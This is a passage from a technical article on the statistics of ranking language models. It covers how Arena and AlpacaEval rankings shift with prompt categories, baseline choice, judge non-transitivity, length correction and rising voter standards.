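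The categories should be fixed before anyone sees the results, and they should not overlap. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) points out that Arena's tags overlap, since one prompt can count as creative, specific and technical at once. Leaving out the creative prompts then also removes many tagged as specific, so a change in the ranking could be due to either.

### Where rankings changed and where they held

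Arena's Hard Prompts category, which Li and colleagues introduced in May 2024, is an early public example of a ranking that changed with the prompts. At the time, Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed about as well as GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on English prompts overall, but ranked well below it on the hard ones. A language model had sorted the prompts by the seven hardness criteria, but visitors' votes determined both rankings.

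Some of the other changes are easy to misread because Arena's scores are relative. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Phi-3 all improved notably on hard prompts in a comparison that fixed Mixtral-8x7B at the same score on both lists. This shows that the three models gained on Mixtral, but not whether they handled hard prompts well or Mixtral handled them badly.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) did a much finer analysis in *Who Defines "Best"?*, using 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. A language model described each prompt's topic in a few words, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 400 groups. A second language model, with manual corrections, then arranged these groups into 53 broader categories. About 30% of the prompts were about software development and AI.

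Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate in each of the 53 categories and compared each ranking with the overall one. The Spearman correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was only 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for web frontends, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in maths.

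Some of this variation must be noise. Excluding ties, an average category has about 1,850 votes, or 70 per model, and a win rate based on 70 votes has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Category rankings would therefore differ from the overall ranking even if the models' relative strengths were the same on every topic. Plain win rates also depend on which opponents a model happened to be paired with.

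MiniMax-M1 won 138 votes in maths and lost 30, a win rate more than eight standard errors above its win rate in other categories. A difference that large would almost never occur by chance, even among the roughly 2,800 pairings of 53 models with 53 categories. The evidence that MiniMax-M1 did unusually well in maths is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was the best of the 53 models there.

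Jung and colleagues also found more than 1,000 prompts that contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner on 79% of them, compared with 72.5% of all prompts. Jung and colleagues suggest that these choices were arbitrary, though some voters may have preferred a warmer or shorter reply. Greetings made up under 1% of the votes, so they can have had little effect on the overall ranking. But *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding prompts of a chosen kind, up to about 10% of all battles, could raise a model by as many as 15 places.

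Other rankings have barely changed when the mix of prompts did. In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) had seven models build interactive data dashboards and added the original human-made dashboards as an eighth competitor. A judge made 3,325 usable comparisons on 120 tasks. They then removed each topic in turn and compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. τ never fell below 0.857, which means that at most two of the 28 pairs of competitors changed order and no competitor moved more than two places. Giving every topic equal weight swapped only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scores were already too close to separate.

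This stability is partly expected, because the tasks span 14 topic clusters and most removals leave the bulk of the test in place. Every task also asks for the same kind of product, so the result shows that a dashboard's subject matters little to the ranking, but not that the ranking would hold for other kinds of work. When Wang and Deng also drew random subsets of the tasks, the average τ was 0.810 with 25 tasks, 0.867 with 50 and 0.945 with 100. The last figure is inflated because a sample of 100 contains most of the 120 tasks it is compared with.

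*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reports a similar result for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It used three sets of weights, chosen in advance: equal weight for each subject, weight in proportion to the number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models' scores changed, but their ranking did not. Llama-3-70B-Instruct led the second-placed model by 9.8, 10.7 and 10.5 percentage points under the three sets. Overturning a lead that large would take much more extreme weights than reordering Arena's closely matched leaders.

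### Giving each prompt its own ranking

Splitting votes into categories leaves few votes in each. An alternative is to fit one model to all the votes and let each competitor's strength depend on the prompt.

#### The contextual Bradley–Terry model

Avelar Menendez and colleagues describe each prompt by a list of features x, such as its length or whether it involves code. The strength of competitor i on that prompt is

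θᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + x·βᵢ.

Here β₀ᵢ is the competitor's strength when every feature is zero, and βᵢ contains one coefficient for each feature. Suppose the only feature is 1 for coding prompts and 0 for others. If A has β₀ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, and B has β₀ = 0.4 and β = −0.1, then A trails B by 0.2 on other prompts but leads by 0.4 on coding prompts, so A's chance of winning rises from 45% to 60%.

Because only differences in strength affect the predicted votes, the method constrains the β₀ values to sum to zero across competitors, and does the same for each feature's coefficients. B's negative coefficient therefore means that B benefits less than the average competitor when a prompt involves code, not that B writes worse code than prose.

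Avelar Menendez and colleagues estimate the difference in strength between each pair of competitors on a given kind of prompt. They simulate the estimation error to find how wide the intervals around these differences must be for all of them to be correct at once 95% of the time. If a pair's interval excludes zero, the data show which of the two is stronger. They then count how many rivals are clearly stronger or weaker than a competitor to find its possible ranks. If two of its nine rivals are clearly stronger and five are clearly weaker, it ranks somewhere from third to fifth.

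Starting from differences matters because two competitors' estimated strengths can share some error, for example through common opponents. That shared error cancels in the difference, so the competitors' separate intervals can overlap even when the data clearly show which is stronger.

The main analysis covers ten models from Arena's 140,000-vote release and uses ten prompt tags as features. The table gives the estimated ranks of Grok-4 and Qwen-Max on several kinds of prompt, with 95% intervals in brackets.

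| Tags on the prompt | Grok-4 | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–4) |
| Maths only | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–7) |
| Creative writing only | 2 (1–6) | 6 (1–10) |
| Specificity only | 1 (1) | 10 (6–10) |
| Six tags typical of complex coding | 10 (10) | 2 (1–3) |
| Four tags typical of creative tasks | 1 (1) | 9 (4–10) |

The last two rows support a real reversal. Qwen-Max is ahead on complex coding prompts and Grok-4 is ahead on creative ones, and the intervals do not overlap in either case. The maths and creative-writing rows do not support any order between the two models, even though Grok-4's estimated rank on creative writing is four places higher. Both models' intervals include first place in those rows, so no other model is clearly stronger than either of them.

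Even the clear results depend on the statistical model's assumptions. The model adds up the effects of the tags, which is valid only if specificity helps Grok-4 equally in a poem and in a program. Few real prompts may carry only one tag, so the single-tag rows may describe prompts that rarely occur. Each interval in the table also covers only one model's rank. Across ten models and ten single tags, we should expect about five of the 100 intervals to miss the true rank.

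The analysis of prompt length described earlier gives much weaker evidence of reversals. For prompts of 89 to 131 tokens, the data established only the first two of five places, and for prompts longer than 1,127 tokens they established none. The effect of length did not differ clearly between any two chatbots, so these data do not show that length changes the order of any pair.

#### Prompt-to-Leaderboard

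A short list of features can miss much of what matters in a prompt. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, had a language model read the whole prompt instead. In open models with up to 7 billion parameters, they replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a Bradley–Terry strength for each of 130 competitors. They then trained the modified models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The trained models can rank the competitors on a new prompt before any of them has answered it.

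To rank models for a whole population of prompts, Frick and colleagues average the predicted win probabilities and fit one set of strengths to the result. Averaging the strengths directly can give a different winner. Suppose A is stronger than B by 4 on 40% of prompts and weaker by 2 on the other 60%. A's average advantage is +0.4, but A wins only 46% of the time overall, with 98% on the first group and 12% on the second. A larger lead adds little to the win rate once A is almost certain to win.

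On 41,507 votes held out from training, the method predicted voters' choices much better than a single overall ranking did. Its improvement over the overall ranking was several times as large as the overall ranking's improvement over guessing. Frick and colleagues also used the rankings to build a router, which sends each prompt to the model expected to do best on it. They entered four versions on Arena in January 2025, and all four scored higher than Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model available to them. The best version led by 25 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of votes against that model.

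The router's result is stronger evidence of real differences between prompts than a table of category rankings, because the router was tested on new votes. If one model had been best on every prompt, a router could not have beaten it. But the result does not show that the predicted ranking for any particular prompt is right, and the method gives no uncertainty intervals for the model strengths it estimates for each prompt.

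Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for one category needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are about SQL, a database language, so collecting enough of them would take around a million votes in total. Their method came close to the voters' rankings for Chinese and maths prompts after averaging over 100 to 250 prompts, not counting the 1.5 million votes used in training. Both categories are large enough to have an ordinary ranking to check the method against, but the rare categories where it would be most useful are not.

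### Deleted votes and changes in sampling

A ranking can also be fragile when the mix of prompts stays the same. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost those two votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

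The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ranking to confirm the change. The two votes are therefore a worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost certainly have no effect. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) confirmed in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that random changes barely affected the rankings in seven datasets. Under a stricter criterion, which required the lower model to move ahead with no overlap between the two confidence intervals, a reversal took about 13 times as many changes on average.

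Deleting votes mainly shows how close a contest is. It can't show whether the leader would lose on a different kind of prompt, and a model that keeps its lead may still be ahead only because of one category of prompts. In MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes to change the leader. They suggest that the better questions and expert voters made the ranking more robust. But MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

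Changes in sampling over time can affect a model's prompts and opponents. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena chooses which two models a visitor sees and changes the sampling weights as it adds and retires models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, about ten times the highest rate for models from the non-profit Allen AI. The share of prompts in languages other than English also rose, from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so early retirement could be a source of the confounding described earlier.

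Retiring models can also break the chain of comparisons that puts all models on one scale. The Bradley–Terry model cannot place two groups of models relative to each other if no model in one group has ever faced a model in the other, or if one group has won every battle between them. An analyst can check for these effects by recomputing the ranking month by month and by comparing two models only over the period when both were active.

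*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which scores to publish. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score among them will exceed their true level by about two standard errors on average. Access to Arena prompts can also raise a model's score. When the auditors increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on 500 Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its MMLU score slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. Good performance on one population of prompts may therefore be weak evidence of good performance on another, even when the evaluation samples its own population perfectly.

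### Hidden differences and spurious ones

Jung and colleagues argue that a single overall ranking mostly reflects the topics that dominate the data. For instance, a company choosing a model for data processing from the top of the overall ranking would have overlooked the Claude models. The researchers argue that users should choose and weight the topics themselves, and they built an interactive tool for this and tried it with ten practitioners.

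Even topic labels may be too coarse. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, note that "mathematics" covers both recalling a formula and working through a long proof. They grouped prompts partly by which models did well on them, and the resulting rankings predicted new comparisons better than rankings based on human-labelled topics. However, much of that advantage came from using the result of one comparison on each new prompt. With that result, their clusters improved ranking quality on one benchmark by 26.2%, compared with 14.0% for clusters based on text alone. Without it, the improvements were 11.6% and 10.5%.

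The argument against finer categories is that they produce more false discoveries. Even with all 140,000 votes in Arena's release, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* could only place the second-ranked model, OpenAI's o3, between second and seventh. Its score had a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. In a category with one fifty-third of the votes, the margin would be about seven times as wide, or 47 points, which is more than the 38 points between second and ninth place overall.

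The number of comparisons makes this worse. Fifty-three models form 1,378 pairs, and checking each pair in 53 categories takes about 73,000 comparisons. Even if no pair's relative strength varied by topic, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 3,650 differences. Jung and colleagues report that the model Kimi K2 fell 16 places on political and historical disputes, but they caution that the sample was small. With 1,158 such prompts spread over 53 models, the average model had only 44 votes.

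Both sides can be right. The router's success shows that the best model varies from prompt to prompt, but the intervals in ordinary category rankings are often too wide to show which model is best for which prompts.

Analysts can avoid many false discoveries by testing the difference between categories directly. Suppose A beats B in 60% of 100 coding votes and 50% of 400 other votes. The difference between the two win rates is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the 5% level. These votes therefore don't establish that A is better only at coding, even though the coding result is just significant on its own and the other is an exact draw. Showing that the order reverses takes even more evidence, because A must clearly win in one category and B in another.

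A second safeguard is to look for differences in one half of the votes and test them in the other half. Jung and colleagues repeated their clustering with different numbers of groups, each time labeling categories as having unusual or typical rankings, and 86% of prompts kept the same label. But every repetition used the same votes, so a chance pattern in those votes would have affected all of them.

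## Scoring each answer against a baseline answer

A researcher can remove much of the prompt effect by scoring each policy's answer relative to a baseline answer. One fixed model, the baseline, answers every prompt. If a prompt is hard, or the scorer grades answers to it strictly, the baseline's score falls along with the policies' scores. But the results depend on the baseline, and a badly chosen one can hide real differences between policies or rank the policies incorrectly.

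### Three ways to score against a baseline

Let s(m, x) be the score of policy m's answer to prompt x, and s(base, x) the score of the baseline's answer. The simplest measure is the difference,

Δ(m, x) = s(m, x) − s(base, x).

Subtracting the baseline answer's score from the policy's score cancels the prompt effect b(x), which both scores contain. In the earlier example, policy B seemed to lead policy A by 1.9 points because B's test had more easy prompts. If the baseline scores 7 on easy prompts and 3 on hard ones, A scores 1 point above it on every prompt and B scores 0.5 above it, so A leads by 0.5 on any mix of easy and hard prompts. When all the policies answer the same prompts, subtracting the baseline's scores lowers every average by the same amount and cannot change the ranking.

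Subtracting the baseline's score from an answer's score assumes that a point is worth the same on every prompt. The difference also depends on the baseline's weaknesses and on random error in its score. If the baseline writes bad poetry, any policy tested on many poetry prompts will look better than it should. And if every answer's score has the same amount of random error, the difference between two single answers has twice the error variance of one score. Averaging the scores of several baseline answers per prompt reduces the baseline's random error, but not the effect of its weaknesses.

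The second measure is the win rate against the baseline,

W(m) = (1/N) × Σ w(m, x),

where w is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the sum covers all N prompts. The scorer only has to say which answer is better. If the verdicts come from numerical scores, the win rate removes any distortion on a prompt that leaves the answers in the same order, not just a shift up or down. But it also discards the margin, so a slightly better answer counts as much as a vastly better one.

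The third measure divides the difference by the prompt's spread,

z(m, x) = (s(m, x) − s(base, x)) / sd(x),

where sd(x) is the standard deviation of the scores that a set of reference answers to prompt x receives. If a scorer spreads its scores twice as widely on one prompt as on another, z is unaffected. The assumption is that differences in spread come from the scale and not from the answers. That is often false. Good answers to a unit conversion differ only in wording, so their scores might have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a lead of 0.2 gives z = 2. On a difficult proof with a standard deviation of 2, a policy needs a lead of 4 to get the same z. Dividing by the spread makes a trivial lead count as much as a large one, and it discards information about each prompt's discrimination.

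The spread is also hard to estimate. With five reference answers and roughly normal scores, the estimate of sd(x) is typically off by about 35%. If the five happen to score almost the same, z becomes enormous, so analysts should set a minimum for sd(x).

### How a distant baseline hides a gap

Unlike the other two measures, win rates have the weakness of bunching together near their limits of 0% and 100%. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and two policies are one log-odds unit apart, so the better one wins 73% of their direct comparisons. Their win rates against a baseline depend on how strong the baseline is.

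| Position of the baseline | Better policy's win rate | Other policy's win rate | Gap in points | Prompts needed, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two | 62% | 38% | 24 | 1 |
| 1 unit above the better policy | 27% | 12% | 15 | 1.7 times |
| 2 units above | 12% | 5% | 7 | 3.7 times |
| 3 units above | 5% | 2% | 3 | 9.3 times |

The policies are equally far apart in every row. The last column shows how many prompts are needed to detect the gap with the same reliability, assuming that the verdicts on the two policies are independent. Converting the win rates back to log-odds restores the one-unit gap but doesn't recover the lost precision. A baseline far below both policies causes the same problem, with win rates such as 98% and 95%.

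### Evidence from 22 baseline models

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of baseline, which they call the "anchor", matters. They used Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, such as software and maths problems, and 250 creative-writing requests. Five open-weight judges compared every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs to get a reference ranking. They then took each of the 22 models in turn as the baseline, ranked the models using only comparisons with that baseline, and measured agreement with the reference ranking using Kendall's τ.

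With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, τ was highest (0.957) when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and lowest (0.818) when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so these values correspond to 5 pairs in the wrong order with the Gemma baseline and 21 with the o3 baseline. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked model, was the second-worst baseline, at 0.827.

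The evidence against strong baselines is more consistent than the evidence against weak ones. The o3 baseline came last with all five judges, and its τ was only 0.662 with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.922 with the same judge, above the average, although judges also differ in how they rank the models. In a smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, the worst baseline was a weak model, Falcon 40B, at 0.600. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best, at 0.964.

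Extreme baselines do badly because they keep producing the same verdict. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so a simple record of wins and losses on those prompts can't be used to rank the others. More generally, if a share p of the policies beats the baseline on a prompt, about 2p(1 − p) of the pairs of policies receive different verdicts. That is half of the pairs when p is 50%, but only 18% when p is 10% or 90%.

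The judges in this study could also call a win or loss slight or clear, which separates a few more pairs. Even so, with o3 as the baseline, two policies received different verdicts on an average of only 45% of prompts. The highest average was 61%, with o3-mini as the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the share of prompts with different verdicts the baseline's informativeness, and it accounted for 59% of the variation in τ among the 22 baselines.

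Low informativeness makes a benchmark effectively smaller. Suppose that when two policies receive different verdicts, the better policy has the better verdict 55% of the time. A one-sided sign test, which ignores prompts with equal verdicts, needs 617 informative prompts for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level. Getting that many takes 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative baseline and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. A test that also uses the size of the difference between verdicts would still need about 930 with an average baseline. If the better policy had the better verdict 60% of the time, the sign test would need only 251 to 341 prompts in total, so the benchmark can separate clearly unequal models but not closely matched ones.

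A good baseline recovers the judge's own ranking, which may not match people's preferences. The τ between DeepSeek-V3's rankings and Arena's ranking from human votes was only 0.495 when DeepSeek-V3 compared all pairs, and 0.324 when it used the o3 baseline. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised agreement with human votes by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that choosing a baseline matters about as much as choosing a judge. This comparison slightly favors baselines, because there were 22 of them and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst is usually larger when there are more options.

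They first advise avoiding a baseline where possible. With three policies, comparing all three pairs takes three comparisons per prompt, as many as comparing each policy with an outside baseline. If the question is whether a new training method beats an existing one, the existing method's model is the natural opponent, although the results do not support conclusions about other pairs.

For a longer list of models, they recommend choosing a baseline with middling performance and checking it with a small trial. With eight or more models, ten prompts were enough to estimate how informative each candidate baseline was, and the estimates had a correlation above 0.91 with the full results. The baseline has to be near the middle of the models being compared, because one that suits a mixed list is too weak for comparing only the leading models.

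### Non-transitive judgments

Ranking policies by their results against one baseline assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if the judge prefers A to the baseline and the baseline to C, it also prefers A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval with 20 models and two judges. They counted how often a judge's verdicts on three answers to the same instruction formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

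GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were circular on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were circular on 21–23% of instructions, whichever models it judged. Random verdicts would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular.

Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, explains part of this. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences when the answers swapped places. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the verdicts from both orders produced 17–44% fewer circles than showing the answers in a random order. But some circles remained even where the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more circles, and letting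 it declare ties increased both.

Averaging over all the instructions removed the circles, so whenever A beat B overall and B beat C, A also beat C. A milder inconsistency remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o won equally often against each other, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo also had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but the judge gave it 72%.

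Xu and colleagues also made a ranking with each of the 20 models as the baseline. Only four models held the same rank in all 20 lists, and on average 61% of models had the same rank in a pair of lists. Matching exact ranks is a demanding test, since a tiny change can make two nearly tied models swap places. Some of the instability probably also comes from baselines that are much stronger or weaker than the models being ranked, which push the win rates close together. This would happen even with a perfectly transitive judge.

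Average win rates can be inconsistent even when the judge is not. Suppose a judge ranks three policies in the order A, B, C on a third of the prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Its verdicts are transitive on every prompt, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two-thirds of the prompts. This cycle comes entirely from model-by-prompt interaction, and no choice of baseline can give the right overall order because no such order exists.

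### All pairs or several baselines

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With length control applied to both methods, this raised agreement with Arena's human ranking from a τ of 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, that means 13 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order instead of 17. The improvement is modest and requires ten times as many comparisons, 190 per prompt instead of 19.

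They therefore also tried a tournament similar to a binary search, which chooses each new model's next opponent based on the model's estimated strength so far. Adding a model to a list of 20 then takes about 5 opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Arena's almost as well as the all-pairs rankings did.

A simpler compromise is to use several baselines. With three baselines, 22 models need 60 comparisons per prompt, compared with 21 for a single baseline and 231 for all pairs. If one baseline is weak, one average and one strong, every model has an opponent near its level, and a Bradley–Terry model can combine the results.

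Don-Yehiya and colleagues added baselines one at a time in random order. As they added more, agreement with the all-pairs ranking rose and depended less on which baselines they had picked. But a single random baseline already had an average τ of 0.92, so adding more could raise τ by at most 0.08. Replacing the strongest model with a random one as the baseline raises τ by about 0.10. A researcher using the strongest model should therefore replace it before adding more baselines.

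### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

An answer's length, like its perplexity, can sway a judge for the wrong reasons, whichever model is the baseline. AlpacaEval's baseline is a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues found that telling this model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 22.9%, while telling it to give as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%. In 2024 they introduced a correction that estimates what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

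#### How the regression works

The correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction:

P(m preferred on x) = σ( [θ(m) − θ(base)] + φ(m) × tanh(L) + [ψ(m) − ψ(base)] × γ(x) ),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry loss. The first term is the difference in overall strength. In the second, L is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so an extremely long answer gains little more than a long one. The coefficient φ(m) measures how strongly length affects model m's results. The third term represents the instruction's difficulty: γ(x) is one number per instruction, the same for all models, and ψ measures how much a model's results depend on it.

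The predictions depend only on the product of the ψ difference and γ(x). Doubling every γ(x) and halving every ψ difference would leave them unchanged, so the predictions don't determine the scale of either factor. Dubois and colleagues fix the scale in two steps.

1. They fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard (more than 120 at the time), with ψ(m) − ψ(base) set to 1 for every model. This gives the 805 values of γ(x).
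2. They keep those values and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately.

New models go through the second step only, so adding one does not change the scores of the others.

In the first step, the "instruction difficulty" γ(x) is the amount by which an instruction raises or lowers every model's log-odds of beating the baseline. The name is easy to misread because a high value means the instruction is hard for the baseline compared with the other models. If an instruction lowers every model's quality equally, including the baseline's, γ(x) doesn't change. The values depend on the baseline, so researchers can't reuse them as general measures of difficulty.

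To get the final score, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms, and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions. This removes the effect of length but keeps the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's and φ is 0.8. On an instruction with γ(x) = 0, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term then adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which raises the predicted win probability from 40% to 55%.

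The fitted regression can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, as if one of them had been the baseline. These predictions assume transitivity, so the problem that Xu and colleagues found affects them too.

#### What the correction changed

After the correction, the baseline model's win rate stayed between 41.9% and 51.6% whether it was told to be concise or detailed. Across the models Dubois and colleagues tested this way, the relative spread of win rates fell from 25% to 10%. The Spearman correlation with Arena's human ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 for the 38 models on both lists. The p-value for that improvement was 0.07, so the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive.

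Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally gained. GPT-4-0613's win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. Three open models that were trained on preferences and wrote long answers each fell eight places. At the bottom of the list, Guanaco-13B lost 12 places when its win rate fell by only half a percentage point. The baseline was so much stronger than the weakest models that the last five all had original win rates between 1.8% and 3.5%. With win rates that close, their order is almost meaningless.

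#### Objections to the correction

The regression can estimate how length affects a model's results only if the model's answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes shorter. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. If a model always writes more than the baseline, its win rate at equal length is an extrapolation, because the data include no answers where the lengths match.

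They suspect this happened in one of their experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate a stronger model's answers, and its own answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, but its best gain on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, was 2.45 points. Another version of the model gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard but only 5.08 points in length-controlled win rate.

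This is reason for suspicion but not proof, because the two benchmarks measure different things and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test for overlap. They suggest prompting such models for shorter or longer answers until the lengths overlap. An analyst can at least plot the length differences and distrust the corrected score if all the differences lie on one side of zero.

Length can still affect the corrected scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey word limits. Changing the limits moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of that movement may be legitimate, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. The paper's more basic objection is that many requests have no correct length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences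 or several pages. The paper therefore recommends stating a word limit in the prompt and counting any longer answer as a loss. This removes the ambiguity but also tests the separate skill of keeping to a limit, which one version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded on 49% of prompts.

Dubois and colleagues found a cruder way to exploit the correction. If someone cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaves the good ones at full length, the regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. GPT-4's answers, edited this way, had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ makes the regression attribute losses to the model before attributing them to length. Adding it reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, which was still more than three times the ordinary rate.

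### What evaluators use now

AlpacaEval's official leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page by the software vendor Klu. The software still receives small updates, including an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but results from that judge are not comparable with the published ones.

Arena-Hard v2.0 still relies on a fixed baseline. In January 2026 the developer bzantium (2026) added it to the NeMo Skills evaluation toolkit, with the January 2025 release of o3-mini as the baseline. Among the 22 models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, o3-mini was one of the best choices, with a τ of 0.948. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so o3-mini is probably now an extremely weak baseline for them. The setup also uses o3-mini as the default judge, so any bias towards its own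 answers would favour the baseline.

Leaderboards based on human votes do not need a single baseline. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the site was still adding new models in October 2026. The idea behind length control has also spread to these leaderboards. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one, launched with results from September 2025, that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices while controlling for the length, formatting and loading time of answers.

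### Rising standards and unchanged reference models

A fixed reference can also correct for changes in the people who judge. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a study from November 2026, examined 1,260,967 Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could choose either answer, "tie", or "both are bad". For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%.

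Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty labels of the prompts reduced it only to 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts with a single exchange it was still 1.30. Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Later newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers. The study attributes the change to rising standards as AI models in general improved, though it cannot establish whether voters expected more or merely noticed more flaws.

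Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell in the first months of the data in 2023, when there were few votes and few models. It held steady in 2024, with an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). A pass mark based on "both are bad" votes would therefore have made unchanged models appear to get worse, while a comparison between two of them in 2024 would have shown no change.

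However, this stability applies only to votes with a winner. If an analyst counts "both are bad" as a tie worth half a win to each side, rising standards push every win rate towards 50%. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of decisive votes, but the share of votes that are decisive falls from 70% to 56%, about the same drop as in 2024. The stronger model's win rate then falls from 61.6% to 59.2%, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

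The study also tested whether unchanged models could serve as a reference for removing the drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, it used votes on pairs that did not include that model to estimate how much harsher voters were in each calendar month. It then subtracted these month effects from the model's own results:

adjusted share(m, t) = share of "both are bad" for model m in month t − month effect(t).

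Before the adjustment, "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. After the adjustment, the average trend was 0.19 points a month, with three models still rising significantly and one falling significantly. The month effects came from other models' pairs, so the drift could not have shrunk just because the adjustment fitted each model's own history. Most of the drift must have been common to all the models.

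An evaluation that runs for months can therefore keep a few frozen models in circulation and report other models' absolute ratings relative to the frozen models' ratings. A fixed set of prompts with saved answers would be a stricter baseline, because frozen models still receive new prompts. The raw ratings are still worth reporting, because users whose expectations have risen really are less satisfied.

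Keeping the same reference for a long time conflicts with the need for a baseline close in quality to the policies under test. A frozen model from two years ago is useful for measuring how standards have changed, but it may lose to every new model on nearly every prompt. One solution is to introduce a stronger reference before retiring the old one and compare both with the same policies for a while, so that the overlapping results link the two scales.

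## Checking whether a scorer ranks answers or only prompts

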